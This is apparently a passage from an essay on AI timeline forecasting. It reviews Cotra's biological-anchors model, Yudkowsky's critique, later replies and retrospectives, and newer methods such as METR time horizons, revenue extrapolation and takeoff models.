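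Comparing the models with Cotra's anchors requires converting their training compute into the amount that 2020 algorithms would have needed. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as Alexander reports, each FLOP in 2025 did the work of about 240 FLOP in 2020. Grok 4's training would then be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is above Cotra's lifetime median but about 800 times below her median for short horizons.

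### How models and children learn

A model needs more computation than the lifetime figure mainly because it learns from far more text than a person does. Getting through 15 trillion tokens at 4 per second, roughly the speed of speech, would take 120,000 years. At that pace, training Llama 3.1 would take about 10^13 FLOP per second, a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain, but would last nearly 4,000 times as long as a 30-year education. The total is therefore about 36 times the lifetime figure.

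Cotra put normal reading speed at three to four words per second. Someone who read for 30 years without a break would get through 3 to 4 billion words, while Llama 3.1 was trained on the equivalent of about 11 trillion. But text is only a small part of what a child learns from. At 10^7 numbers per second, the optic nerve delivers 10^16 numbers in 30 years, hundreds of times the model's token count. Children can also test their ideas by handling things and asking questions. They are born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, whereas a language model usually starts with random parameters.

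The training record alone therefore cannot show whether the brain estimate is right. The brain may do more than 10^15 FLOP/s, or people may learn more from each operation. The lifetime figure would be a better guide for a program that learned from as little text as a person does. Such a program might need much less computation than today's models.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks better numbers would not make this kind of forecast reliable. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they know almost nothing about the third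 and can't learn it from biology.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that brains and computers use computation in completely different ways. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, and he considers comparing FLOP just as useless. He thinks the FLOP comparison seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and future AI systems use computation than about how they use energy.

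The comparison with watts is not entirely fair, because the performance of neural networks improves fairly predictably with training compute, which makes compute a more natural quantity to extrapolate than power. But researchers found that pattern by comparing networks with one another, and it does not show how much training a network would need to match a brain.

Yudkowsky also argues that such estimates are predictably too high, because as knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known way to build a mind needs less computation. Around 2006, someone calculated that evolution had used about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain and concluded that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the number at once, though he could not have said which better method would replace evolution. By 2020, Cotra could assume a more efficient method, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters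 step by step to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky expected other methods to make her figures look just as excessive.

Yudkowsky especially doubted her estimate of algorithmic progress. If the computing power required halves every two to three years, it would have fallen by a factor of about 50 between 2006 and 2021. That would mean someone using the techniques of 2006 could have matched any deep-learning result of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing power, and could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times as much as AlphaGo used. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers.

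Finally, he pointed out that Cotra's median was 30 years away. According to a half-serious rule named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasts of strong AI always put it 30 years in the future.

### The replies

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that much of this criticism addressed claims Cotra had not made. She estimated when one expensive method would become affordable, and reasoned that by then someone would probably have succeeded with it or with something cheaper. This did not assume that developers would use the deep learning of 2020. Karnofsky therefore read her estimate as a soft upper bound on the date. Cotra treated it as a rough central estimate, because she thought other difficulties might cancel out the effect of cheaper methods.

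This defense works only if the compute-heavy method would succeed, and Yudkowsky doubted that. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Later models went well past GPT-3 with recognizably similar methods, which supports Cotra on this point.

Karnofsky also denied that the method always produces a forecast of 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same analysis and expected transformative AI within 15. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive compared with the common view that AI was nowhere near. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees that early forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record. It cites Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, who around 2000 both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. But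 those two predictions can only count as successes if AGI arrives at about that time.

### Cotra's revisions and the error in her forecast

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her dates earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and taken the possibility of training with short horizons more seriously. AI had also advanced faster than she expected. None of these reasons involved a new estimate of the brain's computing power.

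In a February 2026 retrospective, Alexander concludes that Cotra's method held up well but that one parameter made its forecast wrong. Effective compute had grown 10.7 times per year, whereas he says she expected 3.6. Her long-run trends imply only 2.5, and his figure may be higher perhaps because she expected training runs to grow faster before 2025. She was close on spending and the price of computation. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she expected.

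Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of image classifiers, which Ngo had cited to Yudkowsky. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but could not yet do so for transformative AI. Without that adjustment, her estimate of algorithmic progress would have been 1.7 times per year, still well below 3. Alexander attributes the rest of the gap to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks.

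The low growth rate had a large effect because Cotra's model used a single value each for the price trend and algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that this made the model's forecast overconfident. A range of values would have given early dates a higher probability. Instead, the model gave a probability of less than 10% to the dates that, by 2026, forecasters considered most likely.

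Alexander also argues that her odd choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly canceled out, so using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same dates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply published the same year, rejects this. It argues that if an economist's forecast included a 10% chance that aliens would multiply GDP and a 10% chance that the world would end, few people would trust the middle of the forecast just because the extremes balanced.

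According to the reply, estimates built from several guesses work well when each guess is off by about a factor of two, because some errors offset others. Five such guesses typically give a result within a factor of five. Cotra's estimate did not meet that condition because its horizon length could be anywhere from 1 to 10^9 seconds.

The two articles also disagree about whether the change of method Yudkowsky predicted has arrived. Since about 2024, developers have improved results by letting models do much more computation before they answer. The reply treats this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, while Alexander considers it too small to count. Cotra's anchors measure only training compute, so they could not account for this extra computation.

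Cotra's horizon is the experience a system needs during training to learn whether a change helped. Alexander concludes that a horizon of seconds was too short because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. This inference is questionable, because the length of the tasks a system can do after training doesn't measure its training horizon. Language models get much of their training by predicting the next token, which has a very short horizon. Their success at longer tasks suggests that training with short horizons can achieve more than Cotra assumed in 2020, as she accepted in 2022.

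### What forecasters use instead

AI Futures still estimates how much effective compute AGI requires, but it now extrapolates from the length of the tasks AI systems can complete instead of deriving the figure from the brain. METR, a research organization, gives models programming and research tasks and records how long human experts need for the same work. A model's time horizon is the length, in expert time, of the tasks it completes about half the time. AI Futures guesses what horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, extends the trend in horizons to that point, and adjusts for a possible slowdown in investment and for AI's own contributions to research.

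Forecasts of this kind can change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its model. Cotra, who now works at METR, also reasons from time horizons. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that the software engineering forecasts she made on January 14 seemed much too conservative by March.

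Task length reflects the abilities in question more directly than FLOP do, but a forecaster still has to guess what length is enough. AI Futures warns that such trends do not always continue and that tests are only a proxy for real work. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore also considers how much AI speeds up the work of AI developers and how much AI companies earn.

A forecast can be based on revenue alone. At the end of 2025, leading AI companies had a combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, and it was multiplying by 4.1 each year. If that continued, it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. AI Futures gives this calculation some weight but notes that every earlier technology boom leveled off, and that nobody knows what revenue would indicate AGI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* considers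 revenue, METR's measurements and AI's role in AI development, as well as counterevidence such as AI's continuing difficulty in running a business.

*Now This Is Forecasting* explains Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which estimates training compute without using a brain estimate. The method uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model whose output is indistinguishable from a person's. It assumes that such a model would be as competent as the person at the task. The forecast dates depend heavily on uncertain settings, including how strict the test for indistinguishability is.

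Two models of how AI could speed up its own development, Tom Davidson's from 2023 and Epoch AI's GATE, still use brain estimates. Both take the training requirement for AGI from Cotra's method. Davidson's preferred settings give 2040, and Epoch AI's give 2034.

Even in Davidson's model, the brain estimate is easy to replace. *Takeoff Speeds Update*, a 2025 revision of the model, assumes that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. It applies Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. This lowers the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which by itself moves the forecast date from 2040 to 2032. Using Epoch AI's faster growth rates alone moves it to 2034, and making both changes moves it to 2028. The 2.5% is also a guess, as the update acknowledges, but researchers can check it against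 the work AI systems do.
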